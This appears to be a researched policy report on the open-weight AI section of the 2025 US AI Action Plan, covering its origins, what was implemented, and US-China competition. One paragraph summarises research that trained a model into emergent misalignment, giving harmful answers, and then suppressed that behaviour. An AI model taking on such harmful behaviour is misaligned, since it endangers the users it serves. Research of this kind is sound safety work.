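# America's AI Action Plan (2025) and its case for open-weight AI

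## What does the Plan say about open models, and where did the section come from?

On 23 July 2025, the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", a policy document on how the United States can keep its lead in artificial intelligence. One of its thirty sections, "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", is about a page long. In it, the White House argues that AI models anyone can download are good for American business, research and the country's position abroad, and that the federal government should support them.

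### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that the model acquires in training by processing a huge set of examples. A model the size of Meta's Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of weights, according to AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, and the file that holds them can be several hundred gigabytes.

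Developers of closed models, such as GPT-5 and Claude, keep the weights and give users access through a website or a programming interface. A lawyer who wants a closed model to summarise a contract has to send it to servers run by the developer or a partner.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, though often not the training data or code. A hospital can download such a model, run it on its own machines so that patient records never leave the building, and train it further on its own notes. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, published a report in 2024. The report's *Background* chapter explains that customising an existing model like this takes far less skill and computing power than training one from scratch. It also explains that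 once people have copies, the developer can neither see what they do with them nor take them back. The French company Mistral, for example, released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

To count as open source under *The Open Source AI Definition*, a model must be released with the code and "data information" behind its weights. The definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that also maintains the usual definition of open-source software. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, qualifies. A researcher can search OLMo's training text to check whether it contains a test question, or retrain the model without a group of documents and compare the results. Many people call Llama and Mixtral open source, but they do not meet the definition, as the OSPO Alliance (2025) notes in its training material. The definition is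 in dispute. It requires enough information for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but it does not require the training data, as BigDATAwire (2024) reported.

### What kind of document the Plan is

President Trump ordered the Plan three days after taking office. Executive Order 14179, in the Federal Register (2025), gave his advisers 180 days to submit an action plan for sustaining "America's global AI dominance". Three officials signed the Plan: Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the special advisor for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who signed as national security adviser. The Plan has three pillars, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The section on open models is in the innovation pillar.

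The Plan has no legal force of its own and provides no funding. Its signatories call its contents "policy recommendations", and the order behind it depends on congressional appropriations and creates no legally enforceable rights. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stressed that the Plan only makes proposals, and that these are limited to what federal agencies can already do. On the day it was published, Trump turned some of the proposals into instructions through executive orders on data-centre permits, AI exports and "woke AI" in government. None of those orders addressed the section on open models.

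### The argument in eight sentences

The Plan's case for open models takes up eight sentences in two paragraphs. It begins by defining open-source and open-weight models, without distinguishing between them, as models that anyone in the world may download and modify.

The Plan says open models have "unique value for innovation" because startups can build on them without depending on a closed provider. It says they also help businesses and governments with sensitive data that "they cannot send to closed model vendors". It calls them "essential for academic research" because rigorous experiments often require a model's weights and training data. This last claim covers fewer models than the section's heading, since only the most open releases include training data. Models like Llama give researchers the weights but not the training data.

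The section does not use the word "sovereignty", but people often apply it to two of these claims, the startup's independence from a supplier and the data holder's control over where information goes. People still make both claims. In 2026 the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* listed data privacy and control over implementation among the reasons for adopting open models.

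The claims about users apply to open models from any country. A startup using a Chinese open model is as independent of closed providers as one using an American model. AI researcher Nathan Lambert commented on the section line by line on the day of its release, in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*. He wrote that most startups building on open models were then using Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, though larger companies were more hesitant.

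The reason for wanting American open models therefore has to come from the second paragraph. The Plan says the United States needs "leading open models founded on American values". It says open models "could become global standards in some areas of business", and that academics in other countries could settle on them too; "for that reason, they also have geostrategic value". This states the value as a present fact, although it depends on open models becoming standards, which may never happen. Strictly, the argument supports only the claim that open models may come to have geostrategic value.

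The signatories also do not explain what a country gains when others adopt its models. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* had explained this a year earlier. If good American models are free to use, foreign governments and companies may decide not to spend the time and money on building their own. Data centres, software and training courses then develop around the American models, and wide use gives Washington more influence over international norms for AI. NTIA added that applications built on American weights would not necessarily preserve democratic values.

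The eighth sentence leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and tasks the government with creating "a supportive environment". Lambert, writing in Interconnects, took this to mean that the government could mostly stay out of the leading laboratories' way, and that someone would have to build organisations whose business interests did not conflict with openness.

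The section doesn't mention misuse or China, though both appear elsewhere in the Plan. The introduction warns generally about the misuse and theft of advanced technology, and the preceding section directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. But the Plan does not weigh the benefits of open release against its risks, as NTIA had done when it warned that rival states could use American weights for military purposes and so get around US controls on chip exports.

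### The five recommended actions

The White House follows the argument with five recommendations:

- Help a financial market for compute (the chips and data-centre time that AI needs) to mature, so that startups and academics can buy it without long contracts.
- Give researchers more private-sector computing, models, data and software through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme.
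- Lay the foundations for a lean and lasting NAIRR operation that can serve more researchers and educators.
- Publish a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, under OSTP's lead, to guide federal research spending.
- Have NTIA bring interested parties together to spread open models among small and medium-sized businesses.

Only the NTIA item mentions open models. The others would make computing cheaper or give researchers more resources, and a startup could just as well use cheaper compute to train a closed model. The compute item does address a real problem. According to Lambert in Interconnects, a startup or laboratory that wants 1,000 AI chips at a low price often has to commit for two or three years. The White House has in mind something like the spot and forward markets for commodities. Lambert also welcomed the NAIRR items, but noted that small allocations to many researchers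 do not produce a leading open model.

The signatories cite governments' sensitive data as a reason to value open models. But FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025) observed that they do not encourage federal agencies to use such models. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, had proposed in 2023 that the government use its purchasing rules to encourage this.

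### Where the section came from

Federal policy on open weights began with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Its best-known provision requires developers to report to the government when training a model passes a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Critics remember the threshold as a burden on open models, but it applies to open and closed models alike and does not limit what developers may release (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023). A separate passage on published weights recognises "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and directs the Commerce Department to consult the public and report back. The same order launched the NAIRR pilot, which appears in three of the Plan's five actions.

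NTIA delivered the report in July 2024, and it was friendlier to openness than many had expected from the order. The agency advised against immediate restrictions (NTIA, 2024) and asked the government to build up its ability to monitor risks. It based its reasoning on marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what closed models and older technologies already pose. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to conclude that they would never be justified. It therefore recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance, and act if a model crossed them. The Plan's section keeps NTIA's support for openness and its geopolitical reasoning but drops the thresholds and the option to restrict.

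Between the two documents, in December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of two models, V3 and R1, along with a free chatbot that went to the top of the app-store charts. Tim Fist (2025), of the think tank Institute for Progress, told a House committee in April that the models were about eight months behind the best American ones. He thought the popular comparison with Sputnik was misleading on technical grounds, but he was concerned about distribution. DeepSeek's models already had over 12 million downloads, against 24 million for Meta's, and large organisations that adopt one supplier's open model may be slow to switch. The Plan's section does not name DeepSeek, so the company's influence on it is an inference, but a strong one, because the section shares Fist's concern about whose models become the standard.

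Trump had revoked Biden's order on 20 January. In February the government asked the public what the new plan should contain. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) listed "open source development" among the possible topics and drew more than 10,000 responses. The Institute for Progress sent one, and Fist drew on it for his testimony, in which he proposed federal prizes for open-source models and asked that NAIRR host American ones. Ai2 sent another, which Lambert co-wrote. His own priority was getting better fully open models built, because academics might otherwise have plenty of compute but only outdated models to study.

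The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a more guarded response. In *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025) urged the government to keep assessing the risks of open-weight models and to be able to protect highly sensitive capabilities if they emerged. They also wanted a way to quickly strip censorship out of Chinese open models. The section adopted the general call for support and the expansion of NAIRR, but its five actions include neither the prizes nor the continuing risk assessment.

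### First reactions

Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the Plan's support for open models as unexpected, because some members of the administration believed that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. There had also been reports that Chinese researchers used Llama for military applications.

The section reversed the Biden administration's reputed position on open models, but it was closer to a continuation of the NTIA report. Michael Horowitz took the latter view in Brandt, Duffy and colleagues' *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan*, a collection of first responses from the Council on Foreign Relations. He counted the focus on open models as part of a bipartisan approach, and worried more that many of the Plan's actions had no specified funding. In the same collection, Sebastian Mallaby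 saw the administration as deliberately accepting a greater risk of misuse in return for faster adoption and a stronger position against China.

Supporters of open models were pleased. Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them, wrote in VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority* that the White House had turned a highly technical topic into "an urgent national concern". The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* was more restrained. It highlighted the expansion of NAIRR, which the organisation had already backed in public comments, and noted that NTIA, the agency that ran the consultation on open weights under Biden, would be responsible for the small-business meetings.

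## Do open models help users and researchers as claimed, and has the government delivered?

The Plan claims that open models benefit startups that don't want to depend on a supplier, organisations with sensitive data, and researchers. All three claims hold up, but more narrowly than the Plan's wording suggests. By December 2026, the government had made clear progress on only two of the five actions it set itself, both concerning NAIRR.

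### Independence from a supplier

Few startups can afford to train a capable model from scratch. Arcee AI, a San Francisco company that makes open-weight models, used to adapt models that others had built. It then spent about $20 million on its own 2025 models, including salaries, data and computing. That was 65% to 70% of its capital, according to *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026).

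A startup that downloads an open model avoids most of this cost. It can train the model further on its own examples, such as past insurance claims. It can keep the same version for as long as it likes, whereas the provider of a closed model can change or withdraw it. If its cloud company raises prices, the startup can move the model to another one. Lambert, in Interconnects, wrote that startups use open models because training is expensive and open models are flexible and cheap to run.

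The startup still needs chips. Arcee's largest model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion weights. It uses only 13 billion of them for each word or word fragment, which reduces computation, but a computer normally has to hold all 400 billion in fast memory. At two bytes per weight, a common format, they take up 800 gigabytes, the memory of ten Nvidia H100 chips. Compression can reduce this, with some loss of accuracy. Most startups would rent the machines, and so depend on a cloud company instead of a model provider. This dependence is milder, because many cloud companies can run the same file. Nearly all of them rely on Nvidia's chips, though, and Dina reported that Nvidia is also buying the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

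The startup also depends on the developer's next release, which the developer has no obligation to publish. Without it, the startup's copy will keep working but will fall behind newer models. In July 2025, ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan* described Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as "done with open source". A company that had built its product on Meta's Llama might have to find an improved model elsewhere and repeat its own training on it.

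### Sensitive data

Hospitals want to keep patient records on site, which is one reason to use open-weight models. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives similar reasons for its laboratories, which may need to run a model inside their own systems, keep one version for years, adapt it to a specialised field and avoid permanent dependence on an outside service. Lambert observed in 2025 that the use of open models was slowly growing in sensitive fields such as health care.

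The Plan says that many businesses and governments "cannot" send their data to closed vendors, which overstates the restriction for many of them. US health-privacy law allows a hospital to share records with a company that signs a contract to protect them, and the large AI and cloud companies offer such contracts. In 2025, Google also began offering its closed Gemini models on hardware in the customer's own data centre, including at sites with no internet connection, so the data stay in the building as they would with an open model.

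With private hosting of this kind, the vendor still controls the model. It sets the price, decides what the customer may change, can end the licence, and may offer the arrangement only to large customers. A hospital that only cares where its records go may do just as well with a privately hosted closed model, which may also be more capable. Open weights matter more to an organisation that wants to retrain a model extensively or use the same version for a decade, or that is too small to negotiate private hosting.

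Organisations that run their own models also take on the security work. The Department of Energy points out that open-weight models still need access permissions, testing, audit logs and other controls, which the institution has to enforce itself. A small clinic may do this less well than a large cloud company would.

### Research

The Plan groups weights and training data together as things researchers need, but some experiments need only the weights. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied why a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as giving poor medical advice, can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5 to behave this way and found a pattern in its internal calculations that accompanied the harmful answers. When they removed this pattern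 from other versions of Qwen, which they had trained on different bad examples, those versions also gave far fewer harmful answers. The researchers had to read and change the model's internal calculations, which users of a closed model cannot do, but they did not need Alibaba's original training data.

Other experiments are impossible without the training data. *OLMoTrace* (2025), by Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at Ai2 and elsewhere, describes a tool that searches OLMo's training text, which contains trillions of words and word fragments, for passages that match parts of the model's answer word for word. Within seconds, a user can see whether a phrase or calculation in the answer also appeared in a training document. The researchers acknowledge that a match does not prove that the document caused the answer. Nobody outside Alibaba could run the same search for Qwen, because the company has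 not published the model's training text.

The Plan's research argument is therefore strongest for fully open models like OLMo, which make up a shrinking share of releases. *2026 DOE Genesis Mission AI Workforce RFI* (2026), a submission to the Energy Department under Hugging Face's name, covers more than 850,000 models and reports that disclosure of training data fell from nearly 80% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. It attributes the decline to developers' incentives and recommends that the department make the release of data and documentation a condition of its funding. The Plan's section on open models has no such condition, though elsewhere the Plan recommends that federally funded researchers disclose the non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in their research.

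### Who would pay for a leading open model?

Critics of the section argued that it set a goal without funding it. Lambert's criticism was about how the government distributes compute. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together in one place for weeks. If the government divides the same number of chips among hundreds of universities, each can run useful small experiments, but none can train a leading model. Lambert thought the officials understood this, and he hoped they would concentrate compute in fewer places.

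Companies have the chips, but Lambert saw little business value in releasing open models. The developer pays for the training, and then any cloud company can download the model and sell access to it. ChinaTalk concluded that either the government had to give at least $100 million to non-profits such as Ai2, the leading American laboratories had to come to believe in a business case for openness, or the government had to force them to release models.

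In August 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build fully open models for science, with $75 million from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. The total passes ChinaTalk's threshold, but the NSF's share alone does not. The Plan almost certainly did not cause the award, which was announced only three weeks later, because the NSF takes many months to review awards of this size. Still, it is the closest the government has come to funding what the section calls for.

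Lambert also defended the section, writing that the executive branch has few ways of its own to spend money or make rules but sends important signals to the rest of government and to companies. Congress controls the budget, so a White House document could hardly have promised hundreds of millions of dollars. Others doubted that agencies could carry out even the modest actions. Graham Brookie of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked in a collection of reactions with Herr and other colleagues whether enough money and expertise would remain after cuts to federal budgets and staff. He gave the NSF as an example, though Lambert had noticed that AI was one of the few fields to gain in its proposed 2026 budget.

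If the Plan's signal of support mattered, private investment should have followed. Dina reports that investors valued Arcee at more than $1 billion in September 2026, in a funding round that a source put at $150 million or more. This is some evidence against Lambert's view that open models have little business value, but investors were betting on future income. The Plan may also have had little to do with the investment. McQuade said he wanted to catch up with Chinese open models because the United States had "dropped the ball on open source", and he would have had that motive without the Plan.

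### What happened to the five actions?

**A market for compute.** Exchanges have designed the products that the White House wanted, but their regulator has been slow to approve them. In August 2026, CME Group (2026), which runs large futures exchanges, announced two contracts that would follow the hourly rent of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. A startup that plans to rent a chip in six months and fears a price rise could buy a contract now. If the rent then rises by 50 cents an hour, a contract for a month of 720 hours gains $360, which covers the increase in the startup's bill. The contract doesn't supply the chip or the money to rent it, so an academic with no budget for compute would gain little.

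CME planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October, subject to review by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The commission first wanted public comments on how exchanges should handle such contracts. Its request cites the Plan's recommendation, as the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (2026) noted, but proposes no new rules. Bautzer (2026) reported in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, objected to the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. CME missed its October date, as Campbell had predicted in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. On 23 October, Duffy was still hoping for approval "sooner rather than later", Basar (2026) reported in *CME on Track for Record Year*. Six days later, Srinivasan (2026) wrote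 in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the commission had more than 100 responses to consider and that exchanges were still preparing to launch.

**More private resources through the NAIRR pilot.** The pilot has grown since the Plan. In autumn 2025, CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* reported that it had reached more than 400 research teams and had 28 private partners. A year later, Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counted about 900 teams and educators. The two counts may cover slightly different groups, but the increase is large. The number of companies and non-profits providing resources seems to have changed little, since the National Science Foundation's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* reports "over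 25".

**A lasting NAIRR.** The government has carried out this action most fully. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). The National Science Foundation asked for proposals for a permanent operations centre on 2 September 2025, six weeks after the Plan, in its *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). A year later it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Their staff will train and support users, coordinate the agencies, companies and universities that provide computing and data, and build a single website where researchers can apply for resources.

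The award provides $7 million a year for operations and coordination, but does not cover research or infrastructure purchases, according to the grant listing in GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The foundation has separate programmes for data and regional computing. In July 2026, one of them funded a system to connect scientific data collections with computing resources, including NAIRR, as CHTC (2026), a computing centre in Wisconsin, reported. But the operations centre will mostly help more people share resources that others provide. This helps researchers who study existing models but does not solve Lambert's problem of concentrated compute. The foundation has also cut some AI research. Government Executive reported that the grants it began terminating in April 2025 included work on detecting deepfakes.

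OSTP asked the public for ideas for a new national AI research plan in spring 2025, before the White House published the Action Plan. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 20 August 2026) says the office "still owes" an AI plan, most likely the research plan. OSTP does not appear to have published it since.

**Meetings on open models for small businesses.** This is the only one of the five actions specifically about open models. There is no public sign that NTIA has carried it out, although it could have held meetings without attracting coverage.

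### The Energy Department's open model

The most direct federal support for open models since the award to Ai2 has come from a programme that the Plan's section on open models did not propose. In November 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Energy to lead the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative as part of the mission on 7 August 2026. It wants a family of American open-weight models that scientists can adapt to fields such as fusion, biology and materials research.

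Arcee is building the first, Genesis-Science-1, with the department's national laboratories. The model is meant for long computing jobs. A scientist might ask it to modernise an old Fortran program, run a series of simulations with it, and report the results with a record that others can check. To train the model, Arcee will recreate such jobs with their real code, data, error logs and failed attempts. People will still approve decisions about safety, publication and the use of resources.

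The department is asking universities, companies and laboratories to contribute in several ways:

- Scientific text, code and data for the early stages of training.
- Worked examples, practice tasks and tests for the later stages.
- Open-weight models with a clear record of where they came from.
- Experts who can review the model's work.

Applicants had only a week from the launch to offer material for early training, although the Department of Energy expects new deadlines every three months. Reviewers check that the material is scientifically relevant, that the contributor has the right to share it, and that it will work with the rest of the system. Successful contributors get early access to the model and credit in the technical report, according to the initiative's website, which the department runs through Argonne National Laboratory (Department of Energy, 2026).

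The launch announcement gives no budget, and Arcee is responsible for the most expensive part. Arcee AI says in *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) that it will obtain the compute and train the model, while the laboratories supply materials, tasks and evaluations. On the same day, it said it had already secured the compute. The government is therefore contributing expertise and data that a startup could not easily get elsewhere, but apparently not the concentrated compute that Lambert wanted.

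The wider Genesis Mission has far more resources. The Department of Energy counts 297 research projects and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners (*The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission*, 2026). Some of the mission's compute will go to Reflection AI, another American developer, which agreed in May to supply the department with models it can customise. Axios reported in *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) that Reflection had not yet released a leading open-weight model but planned to later in the year. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, the mission's director, has rejected reports that his office is diverting other research money to it.

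In August, FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models* described Genesis-Science-1 as under development, and Arcee does not appear to have released it by early December. The planned release includes the weights, a technical report, and some of the practice tasks and demonstrations, but not the training data. Contributors can set terms for how others handle their material. If the plan does not change, scientists will be able to run, inspect and retrain the model, but not search its full training text as they can with OLMo.

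In the same month that the department launched the initiative, OSTP published a national security technology strategy that does not mention open weights. Stan reported that its 24 pages name 15 critical technology areas and list 12 subfields under AI and autonomy. The omission is not a change of policy, since the strategy says its lists are not comprehensive, and open release is a way of distributing AI rather than a separate technology. But OSTP had also led the work on the Plan, which said open models have "geostrategic value", and the strategy would have been a natural place to repeat this. Companies were already getting mixed signals by then. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft and others had published a letter urging policymakers not to ban open models, after a report that some officials wanted to limit their use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source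 AI ban in open letter* (2026).

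## Would leading in open models give the United States influence abroad?

Leading in open models would probably give the United States some influence abroad, mainly over the tools developers learn and the models they build on. But it would give Washington much less control than American closed services do. China is also ahead in open models. Its best one is more capable than the best American one, and developers download Chinese models more often.

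### The step the Plan leaves out

The Plan says open models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards, but it does not explain what a country gains from that. NTIA had given one answer in 2024, when it said that wide use of American models would give Washington more influence over international norms for AI.

An essay in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, makes the broader prediction that the country whose models others use to build their AI will earn the commercial returns and have lasting influence over security and technical standards. But open models are free to download, so it isn't obvious how their country of origin would gain either the returns or the influence.

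### What could a country gain?

Models may spread their makers' values. In Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compares AI models to Hollywood films, which carried American ideas about liberty and democracy abroad. If a student asks a model what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, the answer may depend on who made the model. Chinese models may censor topics to comply with political pressure and domestic rules, as Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

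It is much less clear whether such answers change what people abroad believe. Many businesses use models for tasks unrelated to politics, such as explaining overdraft fees to bank customers. Users can also retrain an open model. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided.

A free model can also increase sales of the chips and cloud services that run it. Nvidia and AMD, two American chipmakers, each published more than 200 model repositories on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, far more than anyone else. Many of these models work best on their publisher's own chips, according to a Hugging Face review that Wallstreetcn (2026) covered in *Over the Past Seven Months, US Open Models "Copied China's Homework"*. Both companies presumably expect the models to help sell hardware.

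But a model and the chips it runs on can come from different countries. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips, and a foreign company that picks a Chinese model will often rent Nvidia chips to run it. China would gain more from foreign use of its models if they ran best on Chinese chips.

There is better evidence that a popular model benefits from its users' work. When a developer adapts a model and publishes the result, known as a derivative, others can build on it. Luong reports that the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 derivatives. The best derivatives repeatedly matched or beat the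 official models on standard tests, especially among small models. A company with a widely used model therefore gets a lot of free research, although its competitors can also use whatever developers publish.

Goodwill is the hardest gain to demonstrate. Owen Daniels argued that China was using cheap open models to extend its influence, particularly in developing countries, according to the Atlantic Council's *Daniels publishes article on China's soft power strategy in AI* (2025). Ng says that people in African countries use DeepSeek and other Chinese models far more than American ones. But a programmer may choose DeepSeek because it is free and capable, without thinking better of the Chinese government.

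### How much hold does the supplier have?

The main objection to the geostrategic argument is that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. CSET points out that adversaries can then use them, even if they lack the resources to design their own models. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers have adopted American open models extensively. DeepSeek, for example, built some of the smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama.

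A company that sells access to a closed model has much more control over who uses it than one that releases open weights. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Washington later lifted the controls on Fable. If the models had been open-weight, neither the government nor the company could have switched off copies that people had already downloaded.

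In this invented example, a software company in Nairobi wants to build a Swahili-speaking assistant for banks. It tests a Chinese open model and an American one, and the Chinese model does slightly better. The company downloads it, rents Nvidia chips for $4,000 a month and trains the model on its own examples.

The Chinese developer receives no fee and sees none of the banks' data. It benefits if the company publishes its Swahili version, which could help improve the next model, and if the company's engineers keep using the tools they know. An American developer would have benefited in the same ways if the company had chosen its model, and Nvidia earns money in either case.

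A year later, a better American model comes out. Retraining and testing it would cost the company $9,000, and the Chinese developer's hold over the company is limited to about that amount. If the new model saved $500 a month in chip rental, the switch would take 18 months to pay for itself, and the company might not bother. If it saved $3,000 a month, that would take only three months.

Supporters of the geostrategic argument reply that influence doesn't require this kind of control. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a RAND study, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) treat open models as a source of soft power. They want the United States to counter China's influence by supporting its own open models more strongly, adjusting export controls and encouraging companies to adopt permissive licences, which let users change and sell a model with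 few conditions. Such licences would give developers even less control, so encouraging them makes sense only if attracting more users is worth more than controlling each of them.

Luong replies that a large user base can matter more than a narrow technical lead. Wide use leads to more derivatives, which attract more users, and the supplier gains a say in technical standards. Luong describes a second loop, in which factories use AI, collect data from their machines and use it to improve the AI. In one Guangdong factory, AI that analysed camera footage cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year.

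The first loop supports the Plan's argument, because foreign developers can contribute to it. The second loop mostly explains why China benefits from using open models at home. A factory in Brazil that runs Qwen on its own computers does not send its data to Alibaba unless it chooses to.

### American and Chinese open models in 2026

The most capable open models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on a combined index of AI tests. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the first closed model to match its score.

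America's position was once stronger. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. Raschka's figures leave out unreleased models, so the gap to the best closed models inside the laboratories may be larger. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, finds that the best open models have been about four months behind on average since January 2026.

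Chinese models also lead in downloads. They overtook American models in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025, according to ATOM project figures cited by Luong. By spring 2026 they had 41% of the platform's downloads, as Long reported in *Chinese Open Models Overtake the US with 41% of Downloads*. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites an August report from Hugging Face. The report counted more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen over six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's.

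A download does not necessarily mean a new user, since an automated system may fetch the same file many times. Most downloads are also of small models. Wallstreetcn reports that, among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under a billion weights account for 83% of downloads and those with over 100 billion for only 1%. China's lead in downloads therefore depends little on giant models like Kimi.

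Estimates of the number of Qwen derivatives vary widely. Luong counted more than 100,000 at the end of 2025 and found that Qwen had more than any Western model family. In August 2026, TMTPost's *Chinese Open Models Rise in a Global Reshuffle* (2026) gave Hugging Face's figure as more than 150,000, while Zhang reported that Alibaba's Qwen team claimed over 300,000. The team may be counting derivatives on other platforms too.

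American developers are now among those building on Chinese models. According to Wallstreetcn, most of the American open models with over 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some were trained further, but others were only compressed or converted to run on different chips.

The evidence about business use is less reliable. Luong reports that a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz roughly estimated that 80% of American startups build on Chinese models. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, applies the same percentage only to developers who use open-source tools. The narrower claim is more plausible, because many startups use only closed models.

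Individual companies provide firmer examples. Airbnb uses Qwen in customer service, and AT&T has replaced closed models with open ones for some tasks, including some Chinese models. According to Long, the six most popular models in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, all came from Chinese companies. OpenRouter makes it easy to compare prices, so it probably attracts customers who especially want cheap models.

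### Did US export controls encourage China's openness?

Daniels and Dohmen want to support open models and adjust export controls. Jin and colleagues provide some evidence on how the two policies interact. They suspected that limits on China's access to advanced chips had made open models more attractive to Chinese developers, who could run and adapt them without depending on a foreign provider.

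They looked at four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and new or revised export controls in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Around each event, they counted how often developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, "forked" projects, meaning they made copies to work on. They compared projects related to language models with other projects, and Chinese activity with American activity.

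Across the four events, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American group. The Chinese increase is about one extra fork a week for every seven projects. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to computing power.

One weakness of the method is that the researchers inferred developers' locations from the time of day, counting activity up to hour 17 as Chinese and later activity as American. GitHub's public records use universal time, so this cutoff would put the European working day and part of the American morning in the Chinese group.

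Other events may also have affected the results. DeepSeek released V3 just over three weeks after the December 2024 controls, and a popular new Chinese model could have increased forking by itself. The October 2022 controls came at the end of a week-long Chinese holiday, so the baseline week was probably quiet. The researchers' comparison with other projects helps correct for the holiday, which would affect those projects too, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 do not include that correction.

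The results fit the idea that export controls pushed Chinese developers towards open models, but they don't prove it, and they don't measure influence abroad. A developer in Shanghai who copies Llama adds to the user base for American models, but may be using it to build a Chinese competitor.

Jin and colleagues also found that American patents almost never mentioned Chinese models, although researchers at American companies often mentioned them in papers. They suggest that companies avoid naming Chinese models in patents out of legal and political caution. Timing may also contribute, because the US patent office usually publishes applications 18 months after filing, so many inventions that use recent Chinese models would not have appeared yet.

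### What other governments want

Foreign governments may not want to depend on either country. Chatham House, a London think tank, criticized the Plan for seeking customers rather than partners. A government that fears dependence could still use American open models, but it would value them because Washington could not take them away. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models gave governments a concrete reason to want their own copies.

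A government with this concern may accept open weights from any country, or build its own model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Because the model does not need a foreign company's servers, its maker has little power over the farmers.

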